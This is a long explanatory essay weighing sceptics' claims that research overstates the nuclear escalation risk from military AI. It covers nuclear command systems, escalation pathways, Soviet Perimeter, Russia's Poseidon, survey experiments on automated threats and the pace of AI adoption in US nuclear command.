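# Claims that research on AI and nuclear escalation overstates the risk

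## What does the research warn of, and what exactly do the sceptics dispute?

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Over roughly the past five years, a growing number of researchers have warned that military AI could make nuclear war more likely. Others answer that this research overstates the risk. Much of the dispute depends on whether people mean the risk of a machine launching nuclear weapons or the whole range of ways in which AI might bring human leaders closer to launching them.

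### How a nuclear order is given

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version consists of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that other states organise NC3 differently, and that outsiders see little of how they do it. The American procedure is public enough to follow step by step.

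If someone fires missiles at the United States, satellites detect the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missiles in flight. The warning system compares sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before military leaders tell the president that an attack is under way. The president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top officers, who describe the attack and explain the options. Only the president has launch authority, the right to order nuclear use. Neither the military nor Congress has to agree, and neither can overrule the order. The president chooses a prepared war plan, or asks for another if there is time, proves his or her identity with codes from a card, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Strategic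 Command passes it to the crews of the missile silos, bombers and submarines.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority. Some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. The nuclear command system also has to meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call "always/never" in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*: the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order.

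Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. This requires survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons and command links outlast the attack, so states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. If one side appears able to destroy the other's second-strike capability with such an attack, both have reason to worry about who strikes first.

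Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Some writers, including Su and colleagues, also require that no state have an incentive to enlarge its arsenal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), by the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, sets out both sides of the present dispute. Horowitz uses the term to mean that war should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may adopt launch on warning, launching when sensors report an incoming attack and before the warheads land. It may also adopt pre-delegation, giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Launch on warning leaves less time to catch a mistake, and pre-delegation increases the number of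 people who can decide to use the weapons.

Another troublesome term is "in the loop". A human is in the loop when an action cannot proceed unless a person approves it. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) how little this might guarantee. In his hypothetical example, a command chain without people turns raw satellite data into a high-confidence recommendation for the leader. The leader still approves the launch, so the chain meets the formal requirement, but the leader knows only what the machine has supplied. Lin adds that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning or only the final decision.

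### Old automation and new AI

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the US military connected its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Most software in nuclear systems is conventional. Programmers write explicit instructions, often of the form "if this, then that", and an engineer can at least in principle trace how an input led to an output.

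Machine learning works in another way. During training, a program adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in a body of data. It then applies those parameters to new cases. Nobody can read the parameters as a set of rules, so it is hard to establish why the system reached a given conclusion, and it may fail badly on a case unlike its training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that developers train on a large fraction of the text on the internet. Nuclear-weapon states already have rule-based techniques in their NC3, according to the European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024), which describes today's deep-learning models as posing "a significantly different and larger set of challenges". (Deep learning is the form of machine learning,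 loosely inspired by the brain, that large language models use.)

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated an American missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Writers on AI and nuclear risk often tell this story, but it did not involve machine learning. Neither did the American false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer. The two incidents are good evidence that computerised warning can fail and that a doubting human can contain the failure, but poor evidence of how often a machine-learning system would fail. It does seem sound to infer, as Lin does, that an AI judging only by the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce.

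### The pathways

Researchers usually describe the danger as a set of pathways by which AI could lead to nuclear use. Five of them recur.

- Automated launch. A machine triggers nuclear use with no human decision at that moment. The usual precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership did not respond, although by most accounts it would have transferred launch authority to local commanders.
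- Faulty early warning. Software shows an attack that is not happening or misses one that is. There is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train such software on simulated data.
- Biased decision support. Decision-support software gathers or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. Its advice could tilt that person towards action, especially given automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output, or its silence, against other evidence they have.
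- Exposure of hidden forces. AI could process the data from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) fast enough to find and follow submarines and mobile missiles. A state that expects to lose its second strike has a reason to use it early.
- Faster conventional war. AI could speed up non-nuclear fighting until leaders no longer have time to judge what is going on. Entanglement adds to the danger: where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications, bases or missiles, an attack on one hits the other.

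Only automated launch removes the human decision. Faulty warning and biased advice can mislead a person, but that person still decides. The risks involving hidden forces and faster conventional war can arise without any AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Lin gives the example of an AI authorised to attack satellites that supply targeting data for conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may see a strategic threat, even if neither side uses AI in NC3.

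In the SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer use a common division of escalation into three kinds. It is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state does not foresee that its actions will cause it, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. A computer starting a nuclear war would be accidental escalation. But a leader who believes that the country's submarines are about to be found and sunk may deliberately order a launch, through a command system that works as designed.

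### Four claims of overstatement

Complaints about exaggeration are several years old. In 2020 James Johnson, then a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, published *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, which blamed science fiction, especially the Skynet computer of the *Terminator* films, for a gap between what people feared from military AI and what it could do. The argument has since grown on all sides. In 2026 Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* described AI as entering an already volatile nuclear landscape, whereas the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* urged the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how escalation might unfold.

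The charge that researchers overstate the risk contains at least four separate claims.

One sceptical argument is that states will not automate launch. Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, makes the most forceful recent case for this in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers magazine in June 2026. His main reason is that political leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Lin, who takes several other AI risks seriously, agrees that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust the launch decision to a computer.

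A second claim is that NC3 is being modernised incrementally. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some projects continue, including in NC3 cybersecurity. Horowitz adds that modern militaries test their systems strictly, and that the difficulty of validating AI hinders the American military's adoption of it.

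Third, sceptics say that the evidence is artificial or missing. Researchers at King's College London drew headlines with simulated crises in which language models readily used nuclear weapons against one another. Leo Keay, who builds on that work, writes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the results give "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Other warnings rest partly on invented stories. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes a "2030 Flash War" in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel, AI systems on both sides recommend one countermeasure after another, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Johnson labels the scenario as fiction and defends the method as a way of finding paths to conflict that ordinary analysis might miss. That is a fair defence of the scenario as a prompt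 for thought, but it does not establish how probable the events are. Horowitz argues more generally that it is too early to assess the use of AI in the nuclear domain empirically.

The fourth claim is that incentives favour alarm. Singer objects that dramatic narratives steer research and grants. Lin's search of work published since 2022 found mostly negative sentiment. One would expect this imbalance if alarm were rewarded, but also if the danger were real, so the imbalance alone does not show whether the research overstates the risk.

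Only some of these claims bear on the size of the risk. The risk is lower if states refuse to automate launch, or bring AI into NC3 slowly and carefully. Weak experiments and funders with a stake in the findings are reasons to trust the warnings less, but they don't show that the danger is small. Horowitz's point about missing evidence counts against confident reassurance as much as against alarm.

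### A narrow charge and a broad one

Sceptics may claim only that researchers and the press overstate the risk from AI in launch decisions, or more broadly that they overstate the total nuclear risk from AI. The second claim does not follow from the first.

A little arithmetic shows why. Treat the five pathways as separate, and let each add a small probability of nuclear war over some period: p₁ for automated launch, p₂ for faulty warning, p₃ for biased advice, p₄ for exposed forces and p₅ for faster conventional war. Let b stand for whatever risk AI removes, for example by recognising a launch sooner and so giving leaders more time to think. The net change is then roughly

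p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ − b.

Perfect evidence that no state will ever automate launch would reduce p₁, the risk from automated launch, to zero, but leave the risks from the other pathways unchanged. The total would fall by much only if automated launch had made up most of it, and evidence that leaders guard their authority jealously doesn't show that it did. The pathways also interact (a faster war makes bad advice harder to check). This makes the total harder to calculate, but ruling out automated launch still doesn't show that the total risk is much lower.

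The main authors in the dispute mostly distinguish between the two versions. Singer holds the narrow one and rejects the broad one outright, arguing that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Johnson mocked Skynet in a 2020 article that also called the effects of military AI "inherently destabilizing", though "not for the reasons you may think". Lin thinks the negative sentiment in the literature has some basis but captures only a small part of what analysts should discuss, including uses of AI that might make nuclear weapons safer.

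Horowitz comes closest to making the broad case that the risk is overstated. Militaries want weapons that work, leaders dislike having their options limited, and hidden forces may be harder to destroy than the warnings suggest. But Horowitz also gives reasons for concern and does not decide which side is stronger. The provisional answer is that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI.

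None of the four concludes that AI's total effect on nuclear risk is small. Anyone defending that conclusion would need evidence on each of the remaining terms, or a good reason to think that b outweighs them.

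## Would a nuclear-armed state let a machine decide to launch?

Sceptics are most confident in their claims about automated launch. Singer, in AI Frontiers, expects that no government will ever let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and gives several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Why leaders would refuse

The argument is that national leaders rarely doubt their own judgement. Singer thinks they would not blindly follow an AI's advice on nuclear use, let alone give up the decision. No president would let software choose even a Supreme Court justice. On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use, because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

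Autocrats should be even less willing to let a machine decide. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. These requests are better evidence than a speech because they show what the military wanted to buy. But they were published, and a state that planned to automate its nuclear forces might not publish requests for that work.

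Generals have their own reasons to refuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that militaries want full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. In 2016, while the US Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, Robin Rand, then head of its Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew on board: "I like the man in the loop". Singer adds that nuclear forces have little need for what AI does best. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which they had to find, hit and check again. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

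There are also technical obstacles. Nobody has data on how to fight a nuclear war, so developers have nothing to train a launch system on. An opponent could feed the system false inputs, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI robust against such manipulation. These are strong objections to a machine that would assess a crisis and judge whether to strike, but weaker objections to a simpler one. A rule such as "if nuclear weapons have exploded here and headquarters does not answer, fire" needs no training data, and Cold War electronics could have carried it out, though someone might still fool the sensors.

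The argument from public opinion is the weakest part of the case. Singer expects that a public outcry would end the career of any democratic leader who proposed automated launch, and notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That figure concerns information in general, not control of nuclear weapons. Public anger also restrains leaders only if the public can remove them and knows about the plan.

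The remaining argument is about control. Singer also treats it as the one that will last, because technology may improve and governments can change or ignore laws. The argument seems right for most leaders most of the time. But it depends on the leader being alive, able to reach the forces and better off keeping the choice open, and in the hard cases at least one of these is false.

### What the nine states have promised

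France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made the broadest joint promise. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper is a policy statement and is not legally binding. Su and colleagues point out that states have yet to explain fully which actions count as critical.

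Biden and Xi said less when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This too was a political statement without legal force, and it covers only the decision, not the information that leads up to it or the steps that carry it out. Singer's paraphrase, that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, is a natural reading but stronger than the statement's wording.

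The United States has also put a commitment into law. Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the existing principle that people must take positive steps to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer lists the section among laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but this overstates what it does. The section declares a policy, uses the word "should", and covers carrying out a president's decision rather than informing it.

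The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no later American statute. Its newest American entry is a May 2026 report for that year's NPT review conference, in which the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. This promise is broader than what Congress wrote, but a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

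The table gives each state's position as the Arms Control Association records it, with the state's vote on a UN resolution of December 2025.

| State | Position on human control | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (unofficial translation) | Against |
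| China | 2024 statement with Biden; November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Abstained |
| France | 2022 working paper, which it recalled in its report for the 2026 NPT conference | Against |
| United Kingdom | June 2022: "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times; 2022 working paper | Against |
| India | February 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Abstained |
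| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | No pledge listed | Against |
| North Korea | No pledge listed | Against |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore made some statement on the question. That number has grown since October 2025, when Su and colleagues counted Russia and India among the states without a clear official stance. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a pledge about launching them would be awkward. North Korea's silence is more worrying. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. The phrase may describe officers acting on standing orders rather than a machine, but North Korea has made no pledge that rules out a machine deciding to launch.

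Despite these promises, no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. In the resolution, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

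The governments that voted against the resolution are most likely content to promise human control on their own terms, but do not want others to define or supervise it. It would be a mistake to read their votes as a wish to automate launch decisions. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but this one asked for more than most of the nine had offered, including published doctrines and work on common measures in international forums. The text also presents human control as a stopgap until the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", though the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

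Su and colleagues observe that each country has its own understanding of "human control", and that some may equate it with having a human "on the loop", who can stop the machine but whose approval it does not need to act. A system that fires unless an officer cancels the launch in time might then satisfy the pledge. The American "in the loop" wording, taken at face value, excludes such a system, but the Indian and Russian statements are too general to show whether they do. As of September 2026, Kimball could find no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and no sustained talks among nuclear-weapon states on putting the principle into practice.

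The pledges make it more embarrassing for a government to build a machine that decides to launch, and they give its own officials something to cite against building one. But outsiders cannot check whether governments keep them, so they are better evidence of what governments want others to believe than of what a frightened government would do. They also mostly leave open the use of AI in early warning and advice.

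### Perimeter: a machine that delegated to people

No state is known to have come closer to letting a machine decide to launch than the Soviet Union. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, worked. Once somebody had turned it on, it monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear attack. If they indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was silent, the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

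Horowitz gives a slightly different version in the 2026 article, in which the system first notifies the General Staff and waits for a response. If none comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders and fires communication rockets that transmit the strike order to watch commanders. Experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Out of the Loop* and much of the popular writing about Perimeter treat its deployment as a fact.

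On both accounts, the machine automatically transferred the power to launch from the leadership to another person and left the launch decision to them. This was pre-delegation with an automatic trigger. It is harder to say how much that person mattered. An officer in a bunker who had felt the explosions and lost all contact with Moscow might have hesitated, or might have treated the transfer of authority as an order to launch.

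Perimeter gives sceptics some support. The Soviet leadership was autocratic, feared losing everything in a first strike and had already accepted a good deal of automation, yet by most accounts it kept a human at the last step. Perimeter is also consistent with the claim that leaders guard their control, because the system took over only when they could no longer exercise it.

But the same case also shows the limit of that claim. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war cannot keep the decision, and must choose between no retaliation, retaliation by subordinates and retaliation by machine. Pride in one's own judgement does not obviously favour any of the three. On these accounts, the Soviet leaders were willing to let sensors and a dead telephone line determine who could start a nuclear strike. Removing the officer as well would have been one more step, though a large one.

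### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon, formerly Status-6, is the other case writers often cite. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, then under development, that would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform. In theory it could wait for years near the coast of the United States or another adversary and then attack quickly.

Its status is uncertain. Horowitz notes controversy over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it and run its nuclear power unit. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia "is developing".

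Russia could deploy Poseidon without automating the decision to launch. If a submarine releases it on the president's order, AI may steer it, but a person has chosen the attack, just as a person chooses to launch a ballistic missile that then flies without a crew. The case is less clear if Poseidon waits off a coast for years, because it must then either receive an order to strike, through water that blocks most radio signals, or carry some rule for acting without one. The published descriptions do not make clear which Russia intends.

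Poseidon weakens one part of the sceptics' case. Horowitz argues that most countries will not build uncrewed nuclear systems if they think this would reduce their control, but concedes that Russia is "admittedly a large caveat". Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Russia, at least, seems to value reach and endurance enough to do without a crew that could notice a mistake.

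### The American proposal for a dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website War on the Rocks that America needed a "dead hand" of its own. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of the argument, new weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike. An attacker might therefore cripple the American command system before the president could order retaliation, and an adversary that believed this was possible would be harder to deter. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

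Their argument uses the sceptics' premise about control to support automation. If an attack could kill or cut off the president within minutes, a system that follows instructions set in advance would preserve more of the president's control than a chain of command that no longer works. Schwartz and Horowitz think this gain would not be worth the risk of a false alarm, and that a country worried about such an attack should protect its second-strike forces instead. That would remove much of the reason for automating without creating a new way to start a war by accident.

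Lin's remark that no serious proposal has emerged to give a computer the launch decision thus needs qualifying. Two American strategists publicly proposed this as a remedy for a recognised military problem. No American government has adopted the proposal, and in all its official statements since then, under both Biden and Trump, Washington has favoured leaving the decision to humans.

### Would automation make a threat more believable?

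Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a state automates its threats to make others back down.

The reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car will probably win, because the other driver can see that he is no longer able to swerve. A computer programmed to launch might serve the same purpose, since it would launch even when doing so was irrational, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account. So a leader might give up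 control in order to make the threat more believable, which the argument from self-confidence does not allow for.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Each used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Respondents first read a version with a vague threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces and adds that Russia could detect such an attack. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, at the first sign of an attack. In the human-controlled treatment, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated treatment, Russia's AI systems would launch as soon as early warning detected NATO's attack. In both treatments, British and American intelligence confirmed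 that Putin had given the order. In the automated treatment, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 in each treatment. Simply making the threat explicit rather than vague raised from 35% to 56% the share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. When a computer rather than Putin controlled the launch, respondents put the probability of nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20% against 10.9%.

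The wording may have helped, because the automated version stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that language for a second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible. The difference in willingness to cross the line was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. Their August 2026 article reports that automation increased the threat's credibility among the public by over 13 points.

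The third experiment matters most for policy, since its subjects were 117 members of the British Parliament, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each member read both explicit threats, in random order. Their average estimate of the likelihood of a Russian launch was almost the same for the human-controlled threat (38.5%) and the automated one (39.1%). They also did not see a significantly higher risk of accident with the automated threat. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. On the full seven-point scale, the shift was 0.18 points, which is statistically significant but small.

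Automation is supposed to work by making the threat more believable, but the politicians gave way a little more without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either explanation could be right, but the experiment was not designed to test which. The shift was small and there were only 117 respondents, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

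The experiments measured how the target of a threat reacts, not whether leaders in Moscow or Pyongyang, who would have to make the decision, would be tempted to build such a system. They show that automation might bring a coercing state some benefit, and in the first experiment it provoked little extra backlash from the target's public. An explicit nuclear threat by itself made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and favour higher military spending, and automating the threat did not significantly add to either reaction.

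Schwartz and Horowitz told their respondents that the system was real, but a real government would struggle to prove this, a further difficulty they discuss in their 2026 article. It would be unlikely to share the source code with an enemy looking for weaknesses. It would also have a strong reason to bluff, because the advantage comes from being believed. A leader who could get that advantage by announcing a doomsday machine would have less reason to build one. If adversaries assume a bluff, building one in secret gains nothing either. Coercion is therefore a stronger motive for claiming to have automated launch decisions than for automating them, although such claims would still be dangerous in a crisis.

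Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects as "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to decide against automation. But they think the danger is real for a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, or one that is losing a conventional war and ready to gamble. That seems a fair reading of their data. The experiments give a reason why a leader might automate, which the literature lacked before, but it looks too weak to overcome the objections unless the leader is already desperate.

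### Who would be tempted

Horowitz makes two predictions about which states are likelier to automate. One is that doubts about a second strike make automation more attractive. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders at the outset may accept the risk of a fast but unreliable machine, which offers little to a state that is sure it could retaliate after any attack. Horowitz suggests that automation might tempt North Korea "or even Pakistan", and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear systems could follow from its conventional weakness relative to the United States. Senior American officials, who trust their own second strike, have sounded far from enthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions.

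The other prediction concerns autocracies that distrust their soldiers. Dictators often organize their armed forces to prevent coups, and they have reason to fear that a crew would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons. Algorithms would let them involve fewer people in a launch. Horowitz expects that autocrats may at first resist delegating power to machines, but that distrust of their own people could lead them to adopt AI more and more.

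This seems to contradict Singer, who thinks autocrats are the least likely to give up the decision. Both claims can be true, because they concern different parts of the process. An autocrat can keep the decision and automate the crews who carry it out. This would not be automated launch in the strict sense, since a human would still have chosen to strike at that moment, and it would be consistent with the wording Biden and Xi agreed on. But it would remove the people who might question a mad or mistaken order. The same desire for control that keeps leaders from letting a machine decide would be their motive for replacing those people with machines.

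Neither prediction has had a real test. Horowitz presents them as theory and calls the matter an empirical question for the years ahead. The Soviet case fits the first, since fear of decapitation prompted Perimeter. It fits the second less well, because a regime that distrusted its officers would probably not have arranged for launch authority to pass to them. Pakistan has publicly supported human control despite its vulnerability. Such support is easy to give, but it is not what one would expect from a state preparing to automate. North Korea fits both descriptions and has made no pledge of human control.

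### How much of the sceptical claim survives

Sceptics are largely right that most nuclear-armed states will not let a machine decide to launch. No state is known to have given a machine the final decision. The main reason to expect this to continue is that leaders and militaries have strong interests in keeping control. They had those interests before any state pledged to keep humans in control, and would still have them if such a pledge were withdrawn. Researchers or journalists who present a computer launching on its own judgement as the typical nuclear danger of AI overstate the risk.

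The claim fails if it means that no government would ever let a machine decide to launch. A leader who expects to die within minutes has less reason to keep control of the decision, and one who is losing a war may see an advantage in giving up some control. Such situations are rare, but they are also when nuclear war is most likely for other reasons, so how the nine nuclear-armed governments usually behave in peacetime is a poor guide to what they would do then. Nobody can reliably estimate the remaining risk, but it is probably small. Most of it seems to come from North Korea and from a Russia facing defeat, rather than from the American and Chinese systems that get most of the attention.

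## How much AI is entering nuclear command systems, and does gradual adoption keep the risk low?

Even if people make every launch decision, AI could still affect the warnings, messages and plans that inform those decisions. Sceptics reply that AI is entering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) slowly, and mostly in places where a mistake would do little harm. The evidence for slow adoption in the United States is fairly good, but the risk depends less on the pace of adoption than on where the software is used and how people behave once they rely on it.

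### What the United States is modernising

American NC3 is a patchwork that the armed forces have built up over decades. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025) that it includes more than 200 separate programmes, from radios to satellites. Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems. Mineiro divides NC3 into a layer that provides constant sensing and communication and a "thin line" that has to keep working through a first strike and the counter-strike.

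Much of the equipment is old. According to *ChatNC3*, a January 2025 Breaking Defense article, NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019, and staff officers may still type in information by hand or pass it on over secure telephones.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034, a projection that the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) cites. That total also covers missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads, so it doesn't show how much will go to command systems, let alone to AI.

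The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles, and the Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to it, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. The new satellites will supplement older ones, which have trouble detecting hypersonic weapons (fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight). As of July 2025, the plan was to replenish the tracking satellites every two years, GAO reports. Hundreds of satellites will produce far more data than analysts can look through, so the network will need a lot of software to sort it, though that software may not use machine learning. The two-year cycle also gives developers regular chances to add new techniques.

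Existing warning systems already detect and track possible launches automatically, but operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. The armed forces are also replacing the aircraft that serve as flying command posts and relay orders to submarines.

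The modernisation was still at a fairly early stage in February 2025, when 30 specialists met for a workshop on the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises their discussion. They thought much of the system was too old to support AI in operation, and that this left some time to decide where AI belonged before anyone installed it.

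### How much of it is AI?

People who know nuclear command systems well disagree about whether they contain AI. A Breaking Defense article described nuclear command and control as the one area that had "remained off-limits" while the American military tried AI on everything else. At the debate the article covered, Mineiro said that AI was already used in almost every part of NC3, including signal processing and the analysis of missile warnings. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3.

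Most of this disagreement is about what "AI" means. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses "classic AI", or programs that follow written rules, at several points in its nuclear forces. One use is merging data from several command centres for early warning. The United States is probably also exploring machine learning. The workshop could not establish whether the country was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

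Mineiro's claim is therefore easy to defend if AI includes rule-based programs, which the military has used for decades. If AI means machine learning, there is little public evidence that it is used in the parts of NC3 that matter most. The distinction also affects the risk, since errors in rule-based programs are easier to trace than errors in machine learning systems.

### Uses of AI, by distance from a launch decision

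More than 60 people from government, industry and research attended a second meeting in February 2026, where they discussed eight kinds of nuclear work in which AI could be used. The Federation of American Scientists lists them as research, maintenance, force management, communications, monitoring of possible threats, planning, advice to leaders and direction of nuclear forces. Participants agreed that the risk varied greatly among them.

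Maintenance is among the nuclear uses of AI furthest from a launch decision. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's August 2026 article *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A wrong answer could leave a missile unrepaired or send a technician after the wrong fault. Either error would be harmful, but neither would look like an attack. Participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that AI for maintenance carries little risk and could make the weapons safer.

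Scharre and Depp report continuing work on AI for cybersecurity in NC3. It seems clearly useful to have software that finds weaknesses before an enemy does, but letting the software act on its findings would be riskier. If it wrongly concluded that an intruder had entered part of a network and shut that part down during a crisis, commanders might lose contact with their forces and suspect an attack.

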